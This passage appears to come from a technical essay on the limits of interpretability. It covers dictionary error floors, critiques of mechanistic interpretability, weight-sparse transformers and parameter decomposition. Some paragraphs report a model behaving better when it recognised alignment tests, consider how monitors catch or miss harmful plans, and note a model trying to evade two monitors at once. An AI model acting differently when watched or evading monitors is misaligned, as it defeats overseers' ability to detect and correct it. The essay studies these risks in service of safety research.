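Worst-case coverage means keeping the error small on every input. The largest error is at least as large as the average, so if the average had a floor, no dictionary of the same class could keep its error below that floor on every input. But an average near zero would not establish worst-case coverage. Researchers could search for inputs on which a dictionary does badly, which would give a more relevant number than FVU. Such a search could still miss failures, so Olah's "never" would need a different kind of argument.

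### The case against full understanding

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole programme is mistaken. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists start from large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also start from large-scale patterns.

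Their central argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out something important about an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a kilobyte. If a billionfold compression kept everything important, the model would not have needed to be so large. The explanation will probably leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases.

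A dictionary of 1.05 million latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B contains about 7.5 billion numbers in its encoder and decoder, almost as many as the model's 9 billion parameters. Each input uses few latents, so its explanation is short even though the full description is long. A lower error floor could make the full description longer if reaching it takes more latents.

One reply is that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind, because an auditor could look up the parts relevant to a particular question. A commenter on Gao's post doubts that this would allow certainty, because the auditor would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which means considering all the detail again. This objection is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but less so for someone who wants an answer better supported than behavioural tests can provide.

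Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one example, researchers spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found components that seemed responsible for a task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. "Roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, since interpretability tools have helped in audits, but the record gives little reason to expect complete explanations soon.

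They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then monitors or changes those patterns. This method doesn't require reconstructing activations, but researchers have to choose the traits in advance, so it doesn't list what else is in the network. It therefore leaves more of the network unexamined than a dictionary does when the goal is to rule out unknown dangers.

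### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team has abandoned its earlier goal of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the approximation error of dictionary learning as significant, with "no signs of going away". This is a judgement about progress and does not depend on whether an error floor exists. Wider SAEs find new concepts in the error terms of narrower ones, which suggests that some of the error is reducible.

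The team's objection to reconstruction error is more basic. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant in practice. It learned more from tests on specific tasks. For example, it expected probes built on sparse latents to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The team now judges methods by their results on such tasks, and says ambitious reverse-engineering should meet the same standard.

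Its main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of the model, and SAE latents worked no better than the simple direction. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment, but doubts that this explains the result.

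The team suspects that networks combine some understandable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics, which the team is willing to ignore or bound. If so, what dictionaries leave unexplained may be mostly that tail. An error floor would then matter little for finding a model's main motives but a great deal for ruling out a rare trigger.

### When partial understanding is enough

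Amodei writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance helps to diagnose more problems. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team values such exercises but warns that the investigators in one of them had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful strategies therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real case.

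According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, meeting a goal of picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Whether it would be enough depends on which concepts are missed and whether the misses are independent.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and a monitor has only a 20% chance of detecting the relevant feature at each step. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so even this weak monitor would catch nearly every such plan. But if the dictionary has no latent for the feature and nothing else reveals the plan, the monitor misses it every time. Missing features and consistently bad reconstructions cause this second kind of failure, and repeated observation does not help with it.

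A second method that fails for different reasons can catch some of what a dictionary misses. If a dictionary misses 20% of harmful plans and a separate check of the model's actions misses 10%, the two together would miss 2%, provided their failures were independent. A model that tried to evade both would make the failures less independent, so developers would need to test the methods together rather than just multiply their miss rates.

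*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The assessment covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, according to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Because an assessment like this does not claim certainty, it can use a dictionary as one source of evidence. An error floor would limit how much the dictionary can lower the estimated risk, but it would not make the argument fail.

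### Circuit tracing and networks with sparse weights

Researchers are also developing methods that do not depend on rebuilding activations from a dictionary, and others that represent the unexplained part separately, as circuit tracing does with its error nodes. Gao describes this approach as giving up some rigour to work on the largest models.

A more radical option is to train networks that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything outside it frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller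 than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low reconstruction error.

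These models have no dictionary error, but parts of them remain unexplained:

- The standard for a circuit was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. More accurate circuits need more connections.
- The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers the 9 that matter for this task.
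- Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. The rest were not explained this way, and a weight that does one thing on the test data may contribute differently to other circuits.

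The larger obstacle is scale. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. They are therefore trying to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges", which translate activations between the two at each layer. A bridge has an encoder with a sparse output and a linear decoder, so it is a kind of SAE. Any translation error is again an unexplained part of the dense model's activation.

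### Decomposing parameters

Parameter decomposition explains a network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters at the company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a correction:

*W* = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ

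Each piece responds to one direction in its input, **v**, and writes to one direction in its output, **u**. If an activation is perpendicular to **v**, that piece does nothing. Training optimizes the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the model's output. Adding the correction Δ to the sum of the pieces gives exactly the original matrix.

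"Any combination" is a strict requirement. Suppose two supposedly unnecessary pieces add +1 and −1 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the result by 1, so the pieces do matter. With thousands of pieces, random tests may never find the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for it during training. This tests the explanation's worst case on each input they try, but not on other inputs. A dictionary's average error does not provide such a test.

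They report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, and less splitting of one feature into many. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But an exact sum of weights doesn't explain the model any more than an exact sum of latents and an error node does. The unexplained part now consists of Δ, the change in output when the unneeded pieces are missing, and any pieces that nobody can interpret.

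Two later methods reduce the computation needed in different ways. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the computation for chosen inputs and assign everything else to one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a small model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation a full decomposition had needed. This method suits an auditor who already knows which behaviour to examine, but it cannot support enumerative safety because it deliberately leaves the catch-all component unexplained.

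*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) jointly decomposes the weights and activations of a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. It ties each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features that the piece reads or writes, which helps to choose between the many possible ways of dividing up the weights. But the method depends again on a set of activation features, so a feature missing from that set could also leave a gap in the account of the weights.
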